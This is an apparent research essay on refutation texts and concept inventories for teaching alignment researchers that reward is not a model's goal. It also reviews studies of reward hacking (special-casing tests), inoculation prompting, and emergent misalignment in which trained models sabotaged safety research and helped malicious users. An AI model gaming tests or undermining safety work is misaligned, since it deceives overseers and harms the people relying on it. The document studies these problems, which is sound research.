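The leading explanation of why refutation texts work is the Knowledge Revision Components framework (KReC), which Panayiota Kendeou and E. J. O'Brien published in 2014. It assumes that nothing can erase information from long-term memory, and that reading can bring old information to mind without effort. When a writer names a misconception, readers who hold it therefore think of it just before they read the correct idea. With both in mind, they can notice the conflict and connect the correct idea to what they already know. The two ideas then compete for activation, or how readily each comes to mind. A causal explanation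 gives the correct idea more connections, which makes it more likely to come to mind instead of the misconception.

On this account, a refutation succeeds if it makes the correct idea stronger than the misconception, even though the misconception never disappears. This fits Shtulman and Young's finding that students answered more accurately after a tutorial but still hesitated.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) examined whether refutation texts help only because they are better written, with clearer links between causes and effects. The researchers used software to score texts from up to 30 studies on features such as how well the sentences connected. Differences in these scores did not predict how much the refutation helped. Danielson and colleagues argued that a benefit that depends so little on circumstances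 probably comes from something basic, such as comparing two ideas in working memory, as KReC proposes. But refutation texts also tell readers outright which answer is wrong, and that could explain the consistent benefit too.

A study by Poehnl and Bogner is a more direct test. It used a modified refutation text that did not explicitly contrast the students' ideas with the scientific ones. *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023) reports that this text failed to produce conceptual change. KReC would predict that result, though a single text could have failed for many reasons.

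### The average benefit

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found that refutation texts had an average benefit of g = 0.41. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations and slightly adjusted for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.41 means that the average reader of a refutation text would do better than about 66% of the people who read something else, compared with 50% if refutation made no difference.

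Refutation texts are often longer than the comparison texts, but the extra length doesn't seem to explain their benefit. In the 18 comparisons where the lengths differed by less than 10%, the effect size (g) was 0.45.

Publication bias is a more serious concern, because researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished. The average effect was 0.45 in journal articles but only 0.11 in the six comparisons from dissertations and theses. When Schroeder and Kucera used a standard method to adjust for missing studies, the overall average effect fell to 0.28.

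Danielson and colleagues searched more widely. They found 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, covering 76 studies and 10,265 participants. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs by 0.37 when the researchers compared scores after reading, and by 0.36 when they also accounted for scores before reading. Inaccurate beliefs fell by similar amounts. The benefit was somewhat smaller in unpublished work than in published work (0.31 against 0.39), but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the benefit is probably real but modest. The two meta-analyses share many studies, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

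Danielson and colleagues also examined whether 26 features of the texts, readers, settings and tests influenced how well refutation works. None made a significant difference. They concluded that refutation texts work consistently, but their results varied more than that suggests. They would expect a comparable new study to find an effect between −0.53 and 1.26, so some refutation texts might do worse than ordinary ones. The 26 features didn't explain this variation, though Danielson and colleagues acknowledged that there were often too few studies of a feature to detect its influence.

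Four studies came closest to the situation of someone reading an essay online, alone and by choice, because the reading wasn't part of a course and nobody in authority was present. In those studies, the benefit after reading was 0.24, which was not clearly different from zero. When the researchers measured changes from before reading to after it, again in four studies, the benefit in that setting was 0.58. Four studies are too few to settle the matter.

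In a 2021 critical review, Zengilowski and colleagues argued that the research was too narrow to support general claims. Nearly half of the articles they reviewed covered Newtonian physics, genetically modified foods, evolution, energy, the seasons or vaccines. Most studies also used a single topic and one set of texts. If one refutation text works better than one expository text, the cause could be the refutation or any other difference between them. Combining many such studies reduces this problem but does not remove it, particularly when the same topics recur.

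### Two weeks later

In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, a paper from the 2025 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, Mason and Geller addressed several of these criticisms. For each of six science topics, they wrote a refutation text and a nearly identical expository text that omitted the statement of the misconception and its refutation. Each of 95 undergraduates read refutation texts on three topics and expository texts on the other three. The students judged the six misconceptions true or false before reading, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. The table shows how often they judged the misconceptions true.

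| When students answered | Expository text | Refutation text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 66% | 61% |
| Immediately after reading | 40% | 21% |
| Two weeks later | 45% | 29% |

Because the texts were so similar, the refutation itself must have caused most of the difference. Two weeks later the students had lost some of the gain, but refutation texts still had a clear advantage. The advantage did not differ significantly between topics, though a study of this size could easily miss a difference. After reading a refutation, students still accepted the misconceptions 29% of the time.

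Earlier studies disagree about how long the benefit lasts. Danielson and colleagues describe a study by Paynter and others on myths about autism. It is relevant here because the participants included teachers, behaviour analysts and speech pathologists. Refutation worked at first, but the effect faded, even among people who knew a lot about autism. Lombardi and colleagues found that the advantage of refutation texts lasted six months after teaching. In Schroeder and Kucera's meta-analysis, the benefit did not shrink as the delay grew, but only two comparisons had a delay of more than a month.

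Mason and Geller also asked students to rate how surprising and how confusing they found each text, on a scale from one to five. Among students who had accepted the misconception beforehand, each extra point of surprise was associated with nearly triple the odds of rejecting it immediately after reading, and nearly double the odds two weeks later. Confusion did not predict whether students rejected the misconception at either time.

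Refutation texts surprised students more than expository texts did, and Mason and Geller concluded that surprise partly explains why refutation works. By their figures, surprise accounts for less than a fifth of the advantage. Even that may be an overestimate, because they measured surprise without manipulating it. Students who read carefully might be more likely both to notice that the text contradicts what they believe and to remember the correct answer.

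### Rejecting a sentence and using an idea

A refutation text might help more with some kinds of question than with others. People may have to remember the text, reject the misconception when they see it, or apply the correct idea to a problem the text did not mention (transfer). The table gives an example of each kind for the principle about reward.

| What the question tests | Example |
|---|---|
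| Recall | According to the text, what does a reward do during training? |
| Rejection | True or false: a model trained on a reward must want that reward. |
| Transfer | Developers trained a chatbot on users' ratings. Will it flatter someone who cannot rate it, and how could you find out? |

The researchers Turner complained about would pass the questions on recall and rejection. His complaint was that they fail at transfer.

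Mason and Geller measured whether students rejected misconceptions. Their refutation texts had already told students that the misconceptions were false, so students could have rejected them from memory without understanding the explanation. *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts through a fine-grained measure*, by Jheng, Catrysse and colleagues, found that people who read refutation texts did no better on true-or-false questions than people who read non-refutation texts, but wrote significantly better explanations. Explaining an idea takes more than recognising a false sentence, so refutation texts may do more than teach people which claims are false. However, people can still explain an idea by recalling what they read.

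The meta-analyses do not give a separate figure for transfer. Schroeder and Kucera used one test from each comparison, preferring tests of conceptual change, then transfer, then comprehension or memory, so their 0.41 is an average over different abilities. Like Danielson and colleagues, they also compared open-ended with multiple-choice questions and found no significant difference. But format is a poor guide to what a question measures, because either format can test memory or transfer.

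Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues reviewed 96 studies of teaching meant to change students' ideas about biology. They classified each study by whether it measured enrichment, which means adding knowledge, or restructuring, which means revising existing ideas. By their classification, 37 of the 96 measured only enrichment, including six of the 19 that used refutation texts. The distinction is hard to apply. Two coders at first agreed on it only about two-thirds of the time, though they agreed almost perfectly about everything else.

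Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues could compare the new teaching with traditional lessons in 33 of the studies, which had 3,841 participants. The average benefit was large, and refutation text was the most effective single method. But sample size and publication bias strongly influenced the results, and the most successful teaching dealt with simpler subjects, such as the heart and blood vessels. In many of these studies, students also discussed the text with a teacher after reading it, so the benefit did not come from the text alone. For these reasons, Danielson and colleagues' figure of 0.37, which excludes studies with discussion, is a better estimate of the effect of text alone.

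A few experiments have tested transfer directly. In *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, participants read refutation texts and then new texts designed to bring the same misconceptions back to mind. In two of the three experiments, reading a refutation reduced interference from the misconception when the new text followed soon after. *Refutation Texts Enhance Transfer of Knowledge* (Beker, Van Boekel and colleagues, 2017) and *Refutation texts compensate for detrimental effects of misconceptions on comprehension and metacomprehension* (2019) also report that refutation supports transfer.

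These results are encouraging, but reading a related text soon after a refutation is much easier than remembering a principle months later while making a forecast about a chatbot. The new texts also brought up the misconception for the participants, whereas an alignment researcher would have to notice it in their own argument.

Another experiment, *Optimizing self-organized study orders*, measured what students did after a refutation. Interleaved practice, in which students mix examples of different categories, can work better than studying one category at a time, but many students don't believe this. To correct such mistaken beliefs about how to study, the researchers combined refutations with prompts that made students reflect on their own learning. Students practised on the styles of different painters and later, as a test of transfer, on species of birds. The intervention led them to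 use more effective strategies, but the study can't show how much the refutations and the prompts each contributed.

Danielson and colleagues caution that a single text may correct a separate claim, such as one about the safety of a food, more easily than a deeply rooted idea. They also count a correction as conceptual change only if the reader has reorganised related knowledge. Someone could learn from a refutation that "models want reward" is false and, as with the fact about falcons, change nothing else in their thinking. Turner similarly said that people had stored the fact without updating their other beliefs.

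### Turner's essay as a refutation text

*Reward is not the optimization target* has all three parts of a refutation text. Turner stated the misconception and quoted passages that he thought contained it, denied it in the title, and explained what reward does instead, using the example of a robot that puts away trash. If KReC is right, the causal explanation is the part most likely to help.

But most refutation texts correct a mistaken belief with a settled fact. Turner corrected the inference that models want reward because they are trained with it, but he also made a forecast in the same essay. Readers with good reasons to doubt the forecast could reject the whole essay, including its correct account of training. Readers who remember only the title might conclude that models will not seek reward.

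Many of Turner's readers denied ever having held the misconception. If they were right, the essay should have done them little harm. Psychologists once worried that repeating a false claim to refute it would make people believe it, but Danielson and colleagues found no sign that this happens widely. A refutation can also warn readers who have never held the misconception, in case they meet it later. The benefit of refutation texts was about the same whether or not researchers had excluded people whose beliefs were already highly accurate.

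The more worrying case is a reader who holds the misconception without realising it. According to KReC, a refutation works by bringing the reader's own idea to mind. But someone who reads that "many people" think models want reward may think of other people's mistakes, or may hold the idea in a form they don't connect with the text. In either case the text would not surprise them, and in Mason and Geller's study the unsurprised students who had accepted a misconception were less likely to give it up. By analogy, "that's obvious" could be a bad sign from someone who has been making the mistake, though it is accurate from someone who hasn't.

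Most experiments distinguish these readers by testing them before they read. The test may also help people learn, because answering it brings the misconception to mind. Danielson and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and others in which people who took such a test had an advantage, though refutation texts beat expository ones overall. Turner's readers took no such test, so neither he nor they have a record of what they believed beforehand.

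### A refutation of both errors

A short refutation of the reward-as-goal intuition could avoid the essay's main difficulty by refuting only the inference, and could also rule out the opposite mistake:

> Many people assume that a model trained on a reward must want that reward. This is wrong. During training, the reward sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces whatever the model has just done. If a coin always lies on the right, the same rewards can produce a model that looks for coins or one that goes to the right. Both score well until someone moves the coin. Some people then conclude that a trained model cannot want reward. This is wrong too. If thinking about the grader helps a model score higher, training can strengthen that habit. We can find out what a model pursues by putting it in situations where the possible goals lead to different choices and observing what it does.

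A bare denial may help only people who already understand the principle, as Speirs and colleagues found when they told physics students to ignore friction coefficients. The paragraph therefore includes an explanation as well. The same explanation corrects both errors, because a reader who understands that training strengthens whatever led to reward can see why wanting reward is possible but not guaranteed.

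No one has tested this paragraph. Danielson and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether several refutations in one text help readers or make them hold on to their mistaken beliefs. Hurried readers might also remember the two refutations and conclude that nobody can say anything about what objectives a model will learn. The last sentence is meant to prevent this, but it is the most abstract and perhaps the easiest to forget. A writer with more space could replace it with a second example, such as the chatbot that summarises reports, and ask the reader how to tell what it had learned.

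## What else helps a principle carry into new problems?

People can learn from a refutation which answer is wrong, but to use a principle on a new problem, they also have to notice that it applies. Most people who had read Gick and Holyoak's fortress story did not notice that it applied to a new problem until they got a hint. Education researchers have tested several ways to help. They studied students, so applying their findings to alignment researchers is an inference.

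### Comparing two cases

Dedre Gentner and her colleagues argue that people who study a single example tend to remember its surface details, such as generals and fortresses. Comparing two examples draws attention to the structure they share, because people have to match the parts of one with the parts of the other.

In a 1999 study, Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Gentner taught management students about contingent contracts. If a buyer and a seller disagree about how well a product will sell, for example, they can make the price depend on eventual sales. Some students compared two cases that used this strategy, while others analysed the same two cases separately. The students who compared them were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation. Both groups read the same cases, so the comparison itself must have helped.

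In 2013, Louis Alfieri, Timothy Nokes-Malach and Christian Schunn combined 57 experiments on comparing cases and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. Comparison helped more when learners looked for similarities, when they received the principle after comparing, and when they were tested immediately. The last result is less encouraging for researchers who may need the principle months later.

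### Starting from an intuition that is right

In a 1993 paper on bridging analogies, John Clement reported that 76% of a sample of high-school students denied that a table pushes up on a book lying on it, although 96% agreed that a compressed spring pushes back on the hand pressing it. He called the spring an anchor, meaning a case that students already get right.

Telling students that the table is like the spring often fails because they don't see the resemblance. So Clement's lessons added cases in between, such as a book resting on foam rubber and then on a thin, flexible board. Each step is small enough for students to accept, and by the end they can see the table as a very stiff spring. Students in these lessons improved considerably more than students in ordinary classes. But Clement compared existing classes, and the lessons also included a lot of discussion, so the analogies may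 not explain all of the difference.

A possible anchor for the principle about reward is the sheepdog. Breeders kept the dogs that herded best, but few people think a sheepdog herds so that it will be bred. A bridge might be a simple game-playing program that someone improves by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the best versions. That program is similar to a network whose weights change a little after each reward. This chain of examples would fail for anyone who makes the same mistake about evolution, and breeding differs from gradient updates in ways that matter for other questions.

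### Trying before being told

When people are told a principle before they work with examples, they can end up practising what they were told instead of examining the examples. Daniel Schwartz and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 128 adolescents learning about density and similar ratios. In one exercise, students had to measure how crowded different companies' buses were when packed with clowns. The examples varied the number of clowns and the size of the bus so that both mattered.

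Half of the students learned the formula first and practised it on these cases. The other half had to invent a formula before they were taught the correct one. Both groups did equally well on ordinary word problems, so a test of the formula alone would have shown no difference between them. But the students who had to invent a formula more often recognised a ratio in unrelated topics, such as the stiffness of springs.

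Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur (2021) examined the order of teaching more broadly in a meta-analysis of 53 studies. Students who tried to solve problems before instruction did better on average than those who received instruction first (g = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), but for children in the second to fifth grades, the results favoured instruction first. Adjusting for publication bias raised the overall estimate to 0.87. Such adjustments usually lower an estimate, so the unadjusted figure is a safer guide.

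A teacher could apply both findings by showing newcomers the two coin policies and asking what could have made them go different ways when the coin moved, even though they had earned the same rewards. The teacher would explain feature strengths only after the newcomers had tried to answer. This is harder to do with researchers who have already heard the explanation.

### Asking two easily confused questions together

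People sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. Ives (2016), in *Cueing and Question Reliability*, gives the example of two wooden blocks with the same mass but different shapes. One question is which block exerts the greater force on a table, and another is which exerts the greater pressure. Someone who sees only the force question may answer it by thinking about pressure, but seeing both questions makes the difference obvious.

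Ives and Stang (2019), in *Using cueing from question pairs to engage students in reflective thinking*, reported that students were "7.2 times" more likely to answer correctly when a question came as part of a pair (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 10.9). The figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40% of students answer correctly when they see a question alone, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 7.2 gives odds of 4.8, which means that about 83% would answer correctly when the question is paired. That is a large improvement, about double the original share.

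It is also an estimate from three questions that had already been piloted. Stang and Ives (2017), in *Engaging reflective thinking during exam-like situations*, had tested nine pairs on 650 first-year students and found an odds ratio of only 1.43, or 1.53 in a logistic regression. The larger ratio would raise 40% to about 50%. Another abstract, *Using cueing from paired questions to engage students in reflective thinking* (2019), reports that many pairs lowered performance even though the overall effect was positive, so a pair needs testing before anyone relies on it.

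For alignment researchers, a pair of questions might be "What did the algorithm use to update this chatbot?" and "What will the chatbot try to bring about?" The answer to the first could be users' ratings while the answer to the second remains unknown. But Ives and Stang measured students' answers to the paired questions, and did not show that students would keep the two ideas apart later, when they saw only one question.

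### Perfect labels and more hacking

Designing an experiment can also force researchers to use a principle when their intuition predicts a different result. They have to commit to either the principle or the intuition, and the experiment can show that they chose wrong.

Suppose a developer can detect every hack and rewards only honest solutions. Someone who thinks a model learns to want whatever earns reward would expect a model trained this way to hack less. Under the principle, though, training might strengthen something else in the honest examples. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested a case like this.

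The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass all of them only by special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected wrong answer for that input. The researchers added a system prompt telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, because otherwise it would not be rewarded. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.

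The researchers then sampled ten attempts at each problem, kept only those that did not hack, and checked them by hand and with a language-model judge. This left 146 examples. In one version of the experiment, they trained the model on these examples with the original prompt. In the other, they removed the encouragement to hack from the prompt, so the same solutions appeared to answer a more innocent request.

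Training reduced hacking while the prompt stayed, but after the researchers removed it, the model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. It mentioned the test cases in half of these passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests, then decided to implement the right logic first. Training on the whole example made both the honest code and the preceding thoughts about tests more likely.

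This can increase hacking. Suppose a model considers special-casing on 10% of problems and does it on 40% of those, so it hacks 4% of the time. After training, it considers special-casing on 40% of problems but does it on only 20% of those. It now hacks 8% of the time, even though it rejects special-casing more often when it considers it.

The same training could reduce hacking in a model that already hacks a lot. If the model starts by considering special-casing on 90% of problems and goes through with it on 60% of those, its hacking rate is 54%. If those figures fall to 60% and 30%, the rate drops to 18%. This fits the results Azarbal and colleagues got when they trained other models on the examples from GPT-4o-mini. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every model, removing the prompt still led to more hacking than keeping it.

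The tests on other models also addressed another explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that does not visibly contain it. Subliminal learning mainly occurs between copies of the same model, so it could not easily explain the results in different models, though it may have added to the increase in GPT-4o-mini. Nobody had run the most informative control, training on the code without the reasoning. The main effect comes from one kind of coding task, and the researchers did not think this effect explained why commercial models hack.

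### Changing what a hack teaches

Azarbal and colleagues changed the instructions so that a model learned to hack from honest examples. Other researchers have used a technique called inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions so that a model learns less of the bad behaviour in bad examples.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. The model normally learned both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out afterwards, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

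The update rule for the coin policy shows how this could work. Suppose a model's score for speaking Spanish is a general tendency of −4 plus the effect of any instruction. Without an instruction, the probability of Spanish is 0.018. With a learning rate of 0.1, a Spanish example then raises the general tendency by 0.1 × (1 − 0.018), or about 0.098. If an instruction adds 6 to the score, the probability becomes 0.881 and the same example raises the general tendency by only 0.012, about one eighth as much.

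Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the technique to hacking. They trained a small Qwen model only on solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test, while asking it for code that would pass that test and fail on most other inputs. They tried four such instructions, and with two of them the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, presumably because it still learned to write code and follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts could not alone explain the result.

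The technique was sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at preventing a model from learning to agree with users' mistakes. In most settings, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training were better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

Recontextualisation changes the instructions between generating an answer and training on it. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), researchers generated answers with a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers paired with a more permissive prompt. To discourage lying, for example, they could ask the model to be honest, then train it on its answers paired with a request to lie. The perfect-labels experiment changed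 the prompt in the opposite direction.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports a test of recontextualisation with a lie detector that caught only 70% of lies, so training could reward the lies it missed. Recontextualised models lied less and scored higher on a measure that gave lies no credit. The 2026 conference version also reports success against models overwriting evaluation functions and flattering users. With a stronger lie detector, however, the method lowered the score compared with ordinary training, and it may make models follow instructions less well.

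In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models knowledge of reward hacks through documents or prompts, then trained them in real coding environments where those hacks worked. As the models learned to hack, they also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated settings.

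MacDiarmid and colleagues then added a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable. The reward still favoured hacking, and the models still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. If the reward alone determined what a model would pursue, one sentence in the prompt should not have made so much difference.

### Follow-ups and failures to replicate

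The finding about Anthropic's models does not hold everywhere. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated much of the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models reliably learned to hack, but they became misaligned only inconsistently. Inoculation showed no clear benefit, and on two evaluations inoculation prompts produced the worst misalignment. The inoculation test used one model and a single training run for each prompt. Training also penalized the model for moving away from the original model, which may have limited misalignment in all the runs.

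Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on more varied environments without telling the models about the hacks. Both learned to hack, but neither became more broadly misaligned. They also tried the reverse of inoculation, calling hacking evil and forbidding it during training. Hacking fell and then recovered, but broader misalignment still did not appear. So whether rewarding hacking makes a model broadly misaligned depends on something besides the reward and the instructions, perhaps the model itself or the documents used in other studies.

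Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated inoculation in *Shallow Beliefs* by training Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Inoculated models learned to hack but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. The researchers then tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a way to help developers find flaws.

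The documents seemed to work, since the model described hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and judged its own hacks more kindly. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary reward hackers. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad behaviour. The result resembles the complaint about alignment researchers, because the model's stated view did not predict its later behaviour, but results from a language model are not evidence about how people learn.

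Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could look safe on standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training prompt. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt requesting them. When they repeated that prompt and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned if the training examples had come from another model, and 11.6% if they had come from GPT-4.1 itself. The smaller figure is the closer comparison for Anthropic's models, which also trained on their own outputs. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting*, reduced the remaining misalignment by training models to behave consistently across prompts.

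Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may arise because a model ties a habit to whatever prompt was present during training and shows it less when the prompt is gone. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) repeated seven earlier set-ups and found that, in some of them, irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, also suppressed what the model had learned. However, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that relevant prompts worked better than placebo prompts. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

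Preventing a bad habit also doesn't guarantee that a good one will form. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim and give the right answer.

### Has the principle changed what researchers do?

These experiments are evidence that alignment researchers have used the principle as well as accepted it. Turner suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour, and he helped to supervise both that experiment and the work on recontextualisation. He later wrote that he got the idea from thinking of reward as reinforcing earlier computations, though he admitted that his prediction had not been precise. Dubiński and colleagues also report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

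How much credit Turner's essay deserves is a separate question, and comments on the perfect-labels experiment reopened the dispute over who made the point first. One commenter thought the result followed from how policy-gradient methods work, but agreed that the safety community had needed the explanation. Inoculation prompting also has a separate source in earlier work, which found that training on insecure code did not make a model broadly misaligned if users had asked for the code for teaching purposes. A researcher could develop inoculation from that finding without thinking about what reward does.

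A commenter also distinguished two claims that Turner's account treats as one. The first is that training on a written line of reasoning makes that reasoning more likely, which the experiment tested. The second is that training strengthens the internal computation that produced an answer. This is less certain, because a different computation might be the easiest way to make the same words more likely.

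Some researchers have used the principle productively, at least when designing experiments about training. They may still overlook it when forecasting a future system's objectives, where they can't check their forecasts against results within a few weeks.

### The coin and the perfect labels

The coin example and the perfect-labels experiment look unlike each other, so they make a useful pair to compare.

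| | Coin policy | Perfect-labels experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the training signal approved | Reaching the coin | Code without special-casing |
| What else was in the approved examples | Going right | Thoughts about passing the tests |
| What training made more likely | Going right, with or without a coin there | Thinking about the tests, which sometimes led to hacking |
| What revealed it | A coin on the left | New problems, without the encouragement to hack |

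The shared structure is that training can strengthen anything in the approved examples, including things the designers did not mean to approve.

Comparing the cases also shows that going right earned the coin policy its reward, whereas thinking about the tests did not help GPT-4o-mini produce honest code and probably made hacking more likely. By the selection formula, training a model on its own attempts should make such thoughts rarer. They became more common because the researchers used a prompt to produce them and removed it before training. When they kept the prompt, hacking fell. Someone who took from the experiment only that "rewarding honest answers makes models hack" would therefore predict the wrong result for ordinary training.

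A new problem can show whether a reader has grasped the structure. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that admits when it is unsure. The developer tells a model to be as persuasive as possible, keeps only the replies that admit uncertainty, and trains the model on them without the instruction to persuade. Many of those replies may also contain flattery or pressure, which the new chatbot could learn to use even when it is sure of the answer.

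## How could one test whether the principle has reached a researcher's reasoning?

A single new problem can show whether one reader has understood the principle. To find out how many researchers use it, and why others don't, someone would need a set of questions whose wrong answers point to particular mistakes in reasoning. Education researchers call such a set a concept inventory.

### From forces to temporal logic

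The best-known inventory is about force. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, wrote multiple-choice questions that make students choose between Newton's ideas and common-sense alternatives, and they linked the wrong options to 28 misconceptions. One question concerns the forces that two vehicles exert on each other, which are equal according to Newton's third law. One wrong option suggests that the student thinks the heavier vehicle exerts more force, and another that the more active vehicle does. About half of the questions came from an earlier test based on students' open-ended answers, according to PhysPort's *Which mechanics research-based assessment should I use in my class?*

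Most physics professors found the questions trivial until they saw their own students' scores. Regular high-school classes in Arizona averaged only 48% after a physics course. In interviews with 20 students, Swackhamer found that those who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong option, but right answers for wrong reasons were "fairly common". Hestenes and his co-authors therefore treated all but the highest scores as upper limits on understanding. They also dropped two questions that most people misread.

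Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) took the first steps towards an inventory for linear temporal logic, a language for stating how a system should behave over time. Its formulas use operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers use it to check software and plan robots' movements, and if they write the wrong formula, their tools apply it anyway. The study began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist make a mistake while briefly introducing the logic. Neither the roboticist nor the audience noticed the mistake.

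Experts may not foresee what confuses a beginner, so Greenman and colleagues had 90 students write questions as well as answer them. Software chose which questions to show, balancing new questions against those that had already produced disagreement. The students wrote 177 questions and gave 1,787 answers, which the team used to identify 15 possible misconceptions. The team then tested a selection of the questions on 57 more students and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Finally, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered, which helped distinguish misconceptions from slips.

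Two of the researchers wrote a code book with 11 tags to classify the wrong answers, and revised it 18 times. People made most of their errors when translating English into logic. The students got 47% of these translations wrong, and the researchers 28%. For example, one task was to write a formula that is true when a red light is on in exactly one state. Some people wrote that eventually the light is on and then stays off forever, but this formula also allows the light to flash several times beforehand.

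So professionals can misunderstand a formal language that they use or read about at work. But Greenman and colleagues studied only whether people understood the logic. Like the screening and target questions in physics, a test for alignment researchers would also have to identify people who understand the principle but don't reason with it.

### Three pairs of questions

The first pair tempts people to infer reward-seeking from the definition of training.

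> Screening: A program steers a simulated boat and earns a reward for reaching the harbour. In training, the only lighthouse is always at the harbour. The program now reaches the harbour every time. On a new map, the lighthouse is far from the harbour. What follows about where the boat will go?
>
> Target: A company trains a chatbot on customers' ratings. In training, the most helpful replies always got the highest ratings. The chatbot now discovers a way to raise its ratings without helping anyone. What follows about whether it will use it?

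The correct answer to the screening question is that the boat might go to either place, because both fit the training. The target question has two wrong options, that the chatbot will use the trick because training taught it to maximise ratings, and that it won't because ratings only shaped its behaviour. The third option, that neither conclusion follows, is correct.

The second pair tempts people to rule out reward-seeking by definition.

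The screening question could read, "A robot earns a reward for delivering parcels. It sometimes follows painted lines on the floor, and it delivers more parcels when it does. Could training leave it with a habit of following painted lines, even where they lead nowhere?" The target question could read, "A language model earns a reward for correct answers. It sometimes thinks about what the grader will accept, and it scores higher when it does. A colleague says that reward only reinforces behaviour, so the model cannot end up choosing answers to please the grader. Is the colleague right?"

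The robot could acquire the habit, and the colleague is wrong for the same reason. Neither answer establishes how likely the habit is. Someone who has learned "reward is not the optimization target" only as a slogan might pass the first pair and fail this one.

The third pair is about supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It never mentions reward.

The screening question is: "Developers train a network to predict the weather by reducing the error in its forecasts. They then let it choose which of two towns to forecast, a choice it never made in training. One town's weather is easier to predict. Does it follow that the network will choose that town?" The target question is: "Developers train a language model to predict the next word by reducing the error in its predictions. They then let it chat with people, which it never did in training. People's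 replies are easier to predict on some topics than on others. Does it follow that the model will steer people towards those topics?"

The answer to both is no. The model might steer people for some other reason, but its low training error doesn't show that it is trying to keep that error low. If people miss this target as often as the first, the word "reward" is probably not the main cause.

Respondents could score well by always answering that nothing follows, so the test also needs questions where something does follow, such as one about a program that always picks the move with the highest predicted reward.

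### Scoring

In a hypothetical example, 200 alignment researchers answer the first pair, 160 pass the screening question, and 64 of those answer the target question incorrectly. The error rate is 64/160, or 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/160), or about 3.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 48%.

These results do not show that the tempting feature misled 40% of the people who knew the principle, because some may have passed the screening question by luck. If 60 of the 200 guessed among three options, about 40 would fail, as in this example, and 20 would pass. About 13 of those 20 would then miss another three-option question, even one with no tempting feature. Others might miss it because they were careless or knew the principle too vaguely to apply it twice.

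A matched question measures these other causes of error. It needs the same principle in a similar setting, but nothing in it suggests a particular wrong answer:

> Matched: A company trains a chatbot on customers' ratings. In training, the highest-rated replies were always both short and polite. A customer now asks a question that the chatbot cannot answer both briefly and politely. What can we infer about whether its reply will be short or polite?

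Again, neither conclusion follows. If 16 of the 160 miss this question, the error rate is 10%, and the tempting feature accounts for the other 30 percentage points of the 40% error rate on the target question. The 95% interval for that difference is about 23 to 37 points if all 16 also missed the target question, and about 20 to 40 if none did.

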